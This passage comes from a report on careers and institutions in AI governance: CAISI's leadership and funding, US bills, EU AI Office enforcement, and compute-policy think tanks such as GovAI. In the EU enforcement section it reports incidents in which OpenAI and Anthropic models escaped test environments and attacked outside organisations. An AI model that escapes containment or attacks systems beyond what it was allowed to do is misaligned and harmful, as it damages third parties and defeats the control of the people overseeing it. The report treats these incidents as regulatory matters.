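In December 2025, CAISI was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, cybersecurity and biosecurity experts, and structural biologists, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It offered projects such as attacking AI agents to find their weaknesses, checking whether benchmarks are statistically valid, and measuring how much more people get done with AI than without it. CAISI has offices in Washington and San Francisco. People can work there as federal employees or guest researchers, or collaborate through a non-profit such as OpenMined, which has signed a research agreement with CAISI.

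In autumn 2026 CAISI officially changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

### Who runs CAISI now

CAISI has had no permanent director since the summer of 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, but the White House removed Burns four days later. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article from the AI policy news site Transformer, attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

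Chris Fall took over the same month. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned three months later. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The acting director is Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who also runs NIST.

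Two White House officials share the management of CAISI. In about April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help run it. In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI is still formally part of NIST, so a new employee could end up answering to both NIST and the White House.

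In June 2026 the administration also told CAISI to stop releasing its assessments of AI models. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross, asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). He argued that published results help other researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

The halt was partial. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and posted a notice of the assessment on its website. In late 2026 it also published guidance on handling incidents during the training and testing of models, and asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI improves people's performance. CAISI therefore still publishes some work on methods and at least some on foreign models, but researchers can be much less confident that their results on American models will be made public.

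### Funding, staff and the limits on hiring

CAISI has about $15 million this year. Congress appropriated $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. Transformer calculates that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at about eight to one because it counts only the $10 million from Congress.

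| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Funding | £66 million a year (about $86 million) | About $15 million in 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Head | Adam Beaumont, interim director in June 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting director |
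| Legal power to test or block models | None | None |

These figures imply that AISI spends nearly twice as much per employee. Some of its money may go to outside researchers as grants, which would make the difference in spending on in-house tests smaller. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities that cost more than £1.5 billion, which a comparison of the two budgets leaves out.

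The Trump administration agrees that CAISI needs more resources. Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that it "can certainly benefit" from them, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the people CAISI needs could easily earn more elsewhere, and he wants them to come for "tours of duty", limited periods of government service. The day before he testified, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

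A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million and proposed an amendment to that effect, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. According to Transformer, the amendment also faced a House rule that prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million.

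The bill also caps how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that too, because the right number was still unclear, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress later raised CAISI's budget but kept a low cap, the cap could prevent the centre from hiring specialists it could afford.

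Pay would remain a problem even with more posts. Most federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the cap in total compensation, and senior researchers at least five times as much. Shares in private AI companies can also create conflicts of interest for people moving into government.

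AISI's top salary of £145,000 is about $190,000 at $1.30 to the pound, which is also just below the American cap. AISI still grew to more than 100 technical staff, so low pay alone doesn't explain why CAISI is small. AISI could offer far more posts than CAISI, as well as visas for foreign researchers. American AI salaries are also higher than British ones, so an engineer gives up more pay to join the US government than the British one.

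### The proposal for a National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to avoid federal hiring rules by sponsoring a new federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that the government pays for but a university, company or non-profit runs. Its researchers would not be civil servants, so the operator could recruit faster and pay more. The best-known centre of this kind is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages.

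The National AI Laboratory would develop tests of AI models, look for security risks and advise on export controls, including whether particular models or chips need them. It would need experienced researchers, developers who can collect data and train models, specialists in running large computers, and policy staff who can deal with companies and other agencies. It could save a lot of money by studying existing models instead of training its own, but would still need millions of dollars of computing a year.

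The Federation says a prototype with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has roughly 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or about $186,000 per employee. At that rate, the $20 million in Obernolte's bill would support about 108 people, and $100 million about 540. Both headcounts are probably too high for a body that also has to buy large amounts of AI computing.

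A laboratory would take time to set up, since recent centres of this type took about 18 months from the first announcement. The government also has to supervise such laboratories. The Energy Department tightened oversight of its own laboratories after complaints about how it managed them, and then faced complaints about micromanagement. The Federation proposes that an expanded CAISI supervise the AI laboratory, so the government would still need strong technical staff. The plan also would not give anybody new power over AI companies.

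### Does CAISI lack authority?

Transformer concludes that CAISI has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. The evidence clearly shows the lack of money, but expertise is harder to measure. CAISI's staff still included Christiano in July 2026, and many people in Washington consider the staff one of the strongest technical teams in government. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had since lost staff. Restrictions on publishing could make these losses worse. The Federation of American Scientists notes that top researchers often accept much lower pay at universities in return for freedom over their research, and CAISI now offers less of that freedom.

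Neither CAISI nor AISI has legal power over companies, but AISI has more influence because it has better access to decision-makers, for instance through Leung's role as the prime minister's adviser and the institute's work with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer gives two examples of CAISI's weaker position. When the administration restricted exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, CAISI appears to have tested the models only days earlier, and its results had little effect on the decision. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

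The published vulnerabilities are weaker evidence than they look because companies choose what to include, and CAISI may have reported problems to them privately. CyberScoop's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* describes CAISI as having quietly become a key hub for assessing AI threats. But an executive order of 2 June 2026 supports Transformer's view. It assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and decide which models to test. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The order did not put CAISI in charge of any of these tasks, although CAISI had been doing unclassified cyber tests for years.

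There is a reasonable case for the administration's choices. The NSA has far more experience of cyberattacks than a standards agency, and publishing results that show how to exploit a model could help an attacker. Even Budd, who objected to the halt in publishing, called the NSA's expertise critical and wanted it to work with CAISI. A White House official told The Information that CAISI's leaders were being brought closer to the president's advisers because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That move could help if CAISI's problem is that nobody listens to it, and it might also attract more money.

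Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings that technology companies dislike. Outsiders would struggle to detect this if CAISI published little. The reorganisation may therefore give CAISI's engineers more influence over decisions but less independence in what they report.

Some members of Congress want to protect CAISI from such changes by writing its duties into law. Obernolte's bill would also commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer reports that lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department's main job of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing models for danger. The Energy Department already has supercomputers and national security staff.

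### What a frontier AI regulator would employ people to do

More ambitious bills would create a regulator with power over companies. They developed from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would establish CAISI in law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary. It would also authorise $100 million for CAISI, move the centre out of NIST and have it license private organisations that audit AI models. Companies would have to hire an auditor but could ignore their recommendations.

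The draft would have overridden many state AI laws, which cost it the support of most Democrats. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall as written, because of its effect on state laws. Seven weeks after the draft appeared, Obernolte and Trahan turned its central provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The bill had four more sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would still have overridden new state rules on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

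Trahan has since revised the bill, and two other proposals compete with it. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Technical work it would require |
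|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluating models and advising when one is dangerous enough to block |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Testing each model in time for a decision |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Working on site at developers; measuring growth in capabilities |

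The SAFE AI Act would change an evaluator's job the most. CAISI's testers now see what a company agrees to show them, whereas an evaluator on site could follow a model during its development. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at power plants. They know their sites well, but the agency has to prevent them from becoming too close to the company. AI evaluators would face the same risk, and many would also be tempted by much better-paid jobs at the companies they evaluate. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, which would give companies a reason to hire more testers of their own.

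How well the MONITOR Act worked would depend on the number of testers. If five companies each released an advanced model every three months, the regulator would have to finish a test about every two and a half weeks. With too few people, it would either delay releases or approve models after a superficial check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise argues that pre-release requirements in general would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. It adds that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new system of private assessors.

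None of these proposals is law, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, so even if it passed early in 2027, evaluators would not be working inside companies before the second half of 2028. Until then, an engineer who wants to test frontier models for the US government can apply to CAISI, or to the agencies that run the classified tests.

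## Enforcing the EU AI Act at the European AI Office

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models. Its evaluators do much the same testing as those at AISI and CAISI, but companies are legally required to cooperate with the Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents and access to models. The Commission can also fine a company or make it withdraw a model from the European market.

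### What the Office enforces

The Commission defines a general-purpose model as one trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", or a risk of large-scale harm. Its developer must also assess and reduce such risks. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

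These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them for the first year. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, did not change that timetable, but it postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs, until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

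The Omnibus also gave the Office more work. The Commission alone now supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). National authorities supervise most other systems, and many of these authorities are behind schedule.

### One model's path through the process

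Suppose a company plans to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model's initial training, 1 × 10^24 to generate artificial training data and 3 × 10^24 for further training. The Act counts all three, so the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 10,000 chips about five weeks. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. The company can argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size.

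A technical specialist checks the arithmetic. If a company has not notified the Commission, the specialist may have to estimate the total training compute from outside, using details such as the number of chips and the length of the run. In this example, an error of about a fifth could change the answer. The specialist also assesses any argument that the model is harmless, perhaps by comparing its test results with those of models already known to be risky.

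The company must keep technical documentation and provide it when the Office asks. The Office can check some of the figures against each other. For example, if a run used far more electricity than the stated compute requires, the Office would have reason to ask questions.

Most large developers meet the safety duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, voluntary rules on transparency, copyright, and safety and security that the Commission released in July 2025 (Euronews (2025)). Under the safety chapter, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that standard, and sends the Office a report by the time it releases the model. It also agrees to report serious incidents. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not (Christoph (2026)). Companies that don't sign must meet the same legal duties in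 another way and can expect more questions.

The specialist's main difficulty in reading a safety report is judging whether the tests would have found a dangerous ability or whether a poor scaffold could have hidden it.

When the report leaves doubts, the Office can send a formal request for information. Specialists can help it ask for specific evidence, such as the transcripts of particular tests, instead of a general assurance. Refusing to answer is enough to incur a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

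If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the company's programming interface, or request the source code. The specialist chooses the tests and determines what access they require. The public version of a model may refuse to help with an attack, so measuring the model's capabilities may require a version without those refusals.

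The Office can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion.

Specialists' work has to stand up to challenges from the company's lawyers, although specialists do not set the fine. Draft procedural rules for cases about AI systems, which the Commission published in October 2026, would let a company's outside advisers examine the evidence. Evaluators may therefore have to defend their test logs to other experts.

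### The dispute over the 10^25 threshold

The AI Act addresses some of the criticisms of training compute as a measure of risk. Its threshold counts compute used to generate synthetic data and for later training, so a company can't avoid it simply by moving work out of the initial training run. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law. However, like other existing thresholds, the Act's threshold doesn't count compute used for inference.

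Legislators also disagree about the compute threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets it at 10^26 FLOP, so the developer of the model in the example would have heavier duties in Europe, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California.

A more practical problem is that the Office mostly relies on companies to report their own compute. Moving the threshold would not help much if the Office could not tell when a company had crossed it. In November 2026 three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent European leaders an open letter. It called for the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

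### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests went to more than 30 developers, and some dealt with copyright instead of safety (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer for such companies.

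A more difficult case, already under way, concerned two similar incidents. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and a Claude model at Anthropic had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

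In September a Commission spokesman said that these companies should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Office found that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient, and asked them for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced this in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

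Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The legal basis for a case is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could still treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. A company would probably find it harder to rely on the exemption if the model that escaped was also on sale in Europe. One of the OpenAI models was its flagship, Sol, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Investigators would need technical evidence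 of how closely the tested version matched the one customers were using.

### Is the Office large enough?

When the Commission set up the Office in May 2024, it planned for 140 staff, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit (Kroet, 2024). By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 and hoped to hire another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Office seems to have fallen short, since Virkkunen gave the total as "more than 140" in 2026.

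Two of the Office's six units do most of the enforcement. The others work on subjects such as robotics, health and AI adoption, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page.

| Date | Group | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Whole Office | More than 125 |
| 2026, before August | Whole Office | More than 140 |
| 2026, before August | AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen | More than 40 |
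| Late July 2026 | AI safety unit, according to Stan | 36 |
| About 1 August 2026 | Safety unit and compliance unit together | 71 |
| During 2027 | Extra posts planned for those two units | About 40 |

The two figures for the safety unit may differ because people left or because the sources counted different kinds of staff. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said that most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The technical share of the whole Office is less clear. The Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds that opened in 2024. They would make up about a fifth of the staff in autumn 2025, but others may have technical training too.

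Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two enforcement units needed at least 200 people. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. If the Commission fills every planned post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111.

The Commission says that the safety unit already has the right skills and that help is available elsewhere, for example from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission is also recruiting. But 71 people for more than 30 developers is only about two per developer, and those people also supervise AI systems on large platforms. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more technical staff than the two units have staff in total. The critics have the stronger argument, at least until the new posts are filled.

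### Getting a job there

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised roughly 40 posts in July 2026. Technology specialists would build and run evaluations and investigate possible infringements alongside lawyers. The Commission wanted machine-learning researchers, software engineers, security and safety specialists, auditors, forecasters, and people who understand AI chips, data-centre infrastructure and the hardware supply chain. Applications closed on 8 September, and the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

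The posts are in Brussels, on one-year contracts that the Commission can extend to a total of six years. Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. They must also register in a central database and pass a computer-based multiple-choice test before appointment, though passing does not guarantee a job.

The AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, according to Transformer. AISI's range is equivalent to about $85,000 to $190,000, though low taxes for EU staff narrow the gap in take-home pay. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025. The Office has still attracted some strong researchers, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI.

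Nationality may matter even among EU citizens. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that there was probably no fixed rule about national balance, only a political wish for it. However, the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a notice for an AI Office post, refers to a list of underrepresented member states, so nationality may have a more formal role in some appointments.

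Recruitment is slow, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait. The European Commission advertised for technology specialists in March 2024, and its *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described that recruitment as still under way in December. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed the same month, and the Office had filled the post by August 2026, some 20 months later, with Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. Applicants are probably better off keeping their current jobs until they have an offer.

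### Part-time and outside routes

Researchers who don't want to join the Commission can advise it through the scientific panel, whose 60 experts must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the Office a formal warning about a model, which can trigger an evaluation, and the Office can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. Its size lets it cover more specialities than the safety unit, but advisers with other jobs can't replace staff who follow a company every week.

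The Office also pays contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. An engineer at a testing company or university could therefore work on these evaluations without going through EU recruitment.

The Talos Fellowship, a training programme for European AI policy, is another route into Brussels policy work. It places some fellows with a policy organisation, often a think tank, for several months. They learn how EU institutions work and meet people who deal with the Office, but they still have to satisfy the Commission's citizenship and testing requirements to work at the Office.

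## Compute policy research at institutes and think tanks

Think tanks employ people to study policy questions that officials have no time to study. A compute researcher might forecast how many models will cross a threshold in three years, or work out whether data centres are cheaper to run in the Gulf. Officials do not have to take the advice, and think-tank researchers rarely see licence applications or unreleased models. But they often have a say in which questions they study, and they can publish most of their findings.

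### How GovAI grew

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of a research group that started at Yale in 2016. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded the centre in 2018 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so GovAI's publications give either year as its beginning. Its 2018 research agenda covered what AI would be able to do, how states and companies would compete over it, and which institutions should govern it.

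In 2021 Dafoe took a senior job at DeepMind. According to the announcement *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Oxford would not let Dafoe hold a university post as well, and the centre's place at Oxford depended on that post. The staff had already considered leaving the university because a non-profit would involve less administration and most of their network worked elsewhere.

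GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30 a year earlier. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice its 2024 spending, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It moved from Oxford to London in April 2025 and now also has an office in Washington. It offers three-month fellowships in both cities. In 2026 GovAI advertised for a chief of staff in Washington, who would work with a future head of US policy.

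Compute has become a smaller part of GovAI's work. In 2025 its website listed compute governance as one of four main research questions. Its 2026 advertisements list six areas, and compute appears only as a question within technical governance: "To what extent is compute an important tool?" The larger teams now study how companies manage risk, how people might misuse AI, and how AI affects the economy.

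GovAI still publishes some compute research. In December 2025 Amelia Michael compared the cost of building and running a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, where American companies increasingly want to build. Michael found that total costs were similar. Energy was cheaper in the United States, but construction cost more and permits took longer. At full load, a site of that size uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour changes the annual electricity bill by almost $9 million.

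If Michael is right, the companies have some other reason for going to the Gulf, such as subsidies or protection against American delays. The estimate is provisional, because nobody had yet built a data centre that large in the Emirates. It also leaves out the time it takes to connect a large site to the grid, which could be a good reason to build abroad even at the same cost.

### RAND, IAPS and CSET

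RAND is far larger than GovAI, with well over a thousand staff, and gets most of its money from the US government. Its compute team is part of the Center on AI, Security, and Technology. Some RAND projects are classified, so nationality and security clearance can matter more there than at GovAI.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is legally part of another think tank, Rethink Priorities of California. Rethink Priorities handles IAPS's operations, and its board oversees the institute. IAPS accepts money only from non-profit foundations and individuals. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University and started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that has also provided most of GovAI's money.

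| Institute | Main funding | Main audience | Example of compute work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Philanthropy | Governments in Britain, the EU and the United States; AI companies | Comparing data-centre costs in the United States and the Emirates |
| RAND | US government contracts, with some philanthropy | Federal agencies, especially in national security | Explaining how the AI Diffusion Rule worked |
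| IAPS | Philanthropy | US policymakers | Erich Grunewald's work on chip smuggling |
| CSET | Philanthropy | US national security officials | Jacob Feldgoise's work on China's demand for chips |

### From a trend in compute to an export rule

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, illustrates how hard it is to trace the influence of research on policy. Lennart Heim was already arguing for some of its main ideas at GovAI in 2023.

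Heim came to the subject through measurement, looking at whether data, algorithms and compute are growing linearly or exponentially. Heim said in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* that the time to alert policymakers is when a trend is exponential. Heim and colleagues had estimated that the compute used to train leading models was doubling about every six months. At that rate, it grows fourfold in a year and about a thousandfold in five.

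Heim explained how governments could use this dependence on compute in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. Fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. Most leading developers owned a cloud business or worked with one, so a government could deal with a few cloud providers instead of every developer. Heim also wanted a registry of anyone with more than 5,000 chips.

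A researcher judging whether this would work has to know what a cloud provider can see. Providers promise not to look at their customers' work, which is why Netflix can run on Amazon's servers even though Amazon has a rival video service. But providers have to count the chips and hours each customer uses in order to send a bill.

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 A100s for 60 days. At their full speed of 312 trillion operations a second, the chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider knows, without inspecting anything, that this rental alone can't have produced a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The provider can't tell from the bill whether the customer was training a model or running one for users, or had rented more chips elsewhere.

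President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included a notification rule for developers and also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. The paper came out the following February, so it can't have caused this provision, though Heim's earlier work might have contributed. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, but Heim didn't join RAND until January 2024.

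The export rule of November 2026 again used data centres as a point of control, with a limit of 12 million TPP. Heim's proposed 5,000 chips would total about 25 million TPP if they were A100s, roughly twice that limit. But anyone who wanted to catch large training runs and leave small users alone might choose a figure in this range, and there is no clear public evidence that the rule's drafters used Heim's proposal. Heim regularly advises governments and AI companies, but such briefings are usually private.

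Researchers' careers are easier to trace than the influence of their papers. GovAI had a direct part in writing the EU's Code of Practice, because its research director, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting. GovAI has also lent staff to the British technology ministry and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and became RAND's president in 2022. These roles gave researchers a chance to influence policy, but they don't show which of the researchers' recommendations made a difference.

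### Lennart Heim's career

Heim studied computer engineering at ETH Zurich and RWTH Aachen, and worked on wireless and embedded systems, neuroscience, and machine learning for small devices. Early in his career, he also measured radio emissions from 5G equipment and worked on a failed start-up that made particulate sensors. The Org's career profile, *Lennart Heim*, also lists a research fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

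Forecasting was another way into policy. Heim went to a workshop on calibration, or learning how much confidence to place in one's own estimates. Participants practised on questions such as how many cows there are in the world. Heim then joined CSET's forecasting platform and met with a group every two weeks to make forecasts. In one project, Heim examined what 70 years of computing trends implied for machine learning.

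Heim co-founded Epoch AI and became a senior research fellow at GovAI. From January 2024 to December 2025, Heim led RAND's compute team and taught AI policy at its graduate school. Heim is now an independent researcher in Washington, studying China's semiconductor industry and how society can adapt to more capable AI. Heim also remains an adjunct fellow at GovAI.

The technical degree, the frequent moves and the several simultaneous affiliations are fairly typical. Many other people enter AI policy from engineering. About a dozen of the 28 people listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* have studied or worked in engineering, computing or data science. Only a few of the 28 mention chips or compute among their interests, so a hardware background is still unusual.

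Heim's timing is much harder to copy. Few people were measuring training compute when Heim started, and governments began to ask about it soon afterwards. Heim also helped to found one of the main organisations that collect the data. A newcomer now has better data but more competition, and would probably need to build a similar reputation before leaving a salaried post for independent research.

### Pay and contracts at GovAI

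GovAI advertises a research post for experienced researchers (*Research Fellow*) and a one-year post for people developing a research career (*Research Scholar*, 2026).

| Post | London | Washington | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Scholar | £75,000–£103,500 | $100,000–$165,000 | 12 months, not renewable |
| Research Fellow | £84,000–£103,500 | $134,500–$170,000 | Two years, renewable |

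At $1.30 to the pound, the highest London salary almost equals the lowest typical salary for a Research Fellow in Washington. In London, GovAI pays about as much as the middle of AISI's scale, but AISI's pension is better, with the employer contributing about £13,700 a year on a salary of £95,000, compared with £9,500 at GovAI. In Washington, a Research Fellow earns more than the starting pay for a grade 13 specialist at BIS, but has less job security.

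Neither post requires a particular degree. Applicants take a test of abstract reasoning and one or two paid work tests, followed by two interviews. Research Fellow candidates also write a detailed plan for their first two years, so an engineer needs some idea of which policy questions are worth answering, as well as the skill to answer them. Some scholars spend most of their year on applied work rather than research, such as starting an organisation or advising policymakers.

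GovAI sponsors visas in Britain but only exceptionally in the United States. Applications for both posts had closed by November 2026.

### Reliance on a few funders

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By July 2022 it had given GovAI nearly $3 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds over $170,000, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Open Philanthropy provided about four-fifths of the three funders' total.

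GovAI has since grown far beyond those sums. In June 2025, Open Philanthropy gave it an unrestricted grant of $2.8 million (Good Ventures, *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*, 2025), which would last less than three months at that year's rate of spending. Open Philanthropy had also given it $441,613 for field-building in February (Good Ventures, *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)*, 2025) and made another grant in May. GovAI's other funders in 2025 included Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and individuals who gave through donation websites.

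Renewal of a researcher's fixed-term contract depends on the institute's next grant as well as on good work. Open Philanthropy has funded several institutes, so if its successor stopped funding compute policy, GovAI and CSET might both cut posts at the same time, leaving their researchers with fewer places to move to. RAND as a whole is safer because it has government contracts, but a team there that depends on philanthropic grants can still lose them.

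Funding seems plentiful for now. GovAI wrote in November 2026 that more funding was available for ambitious projects than ever before, and it was offering founders of new organisations a year's salary and $150,000 in seed money from its partners. That helps an engineer who wants a job next year, but the same funders may not still be interested in compute in five years.

### Do the funders narrow the agenda?

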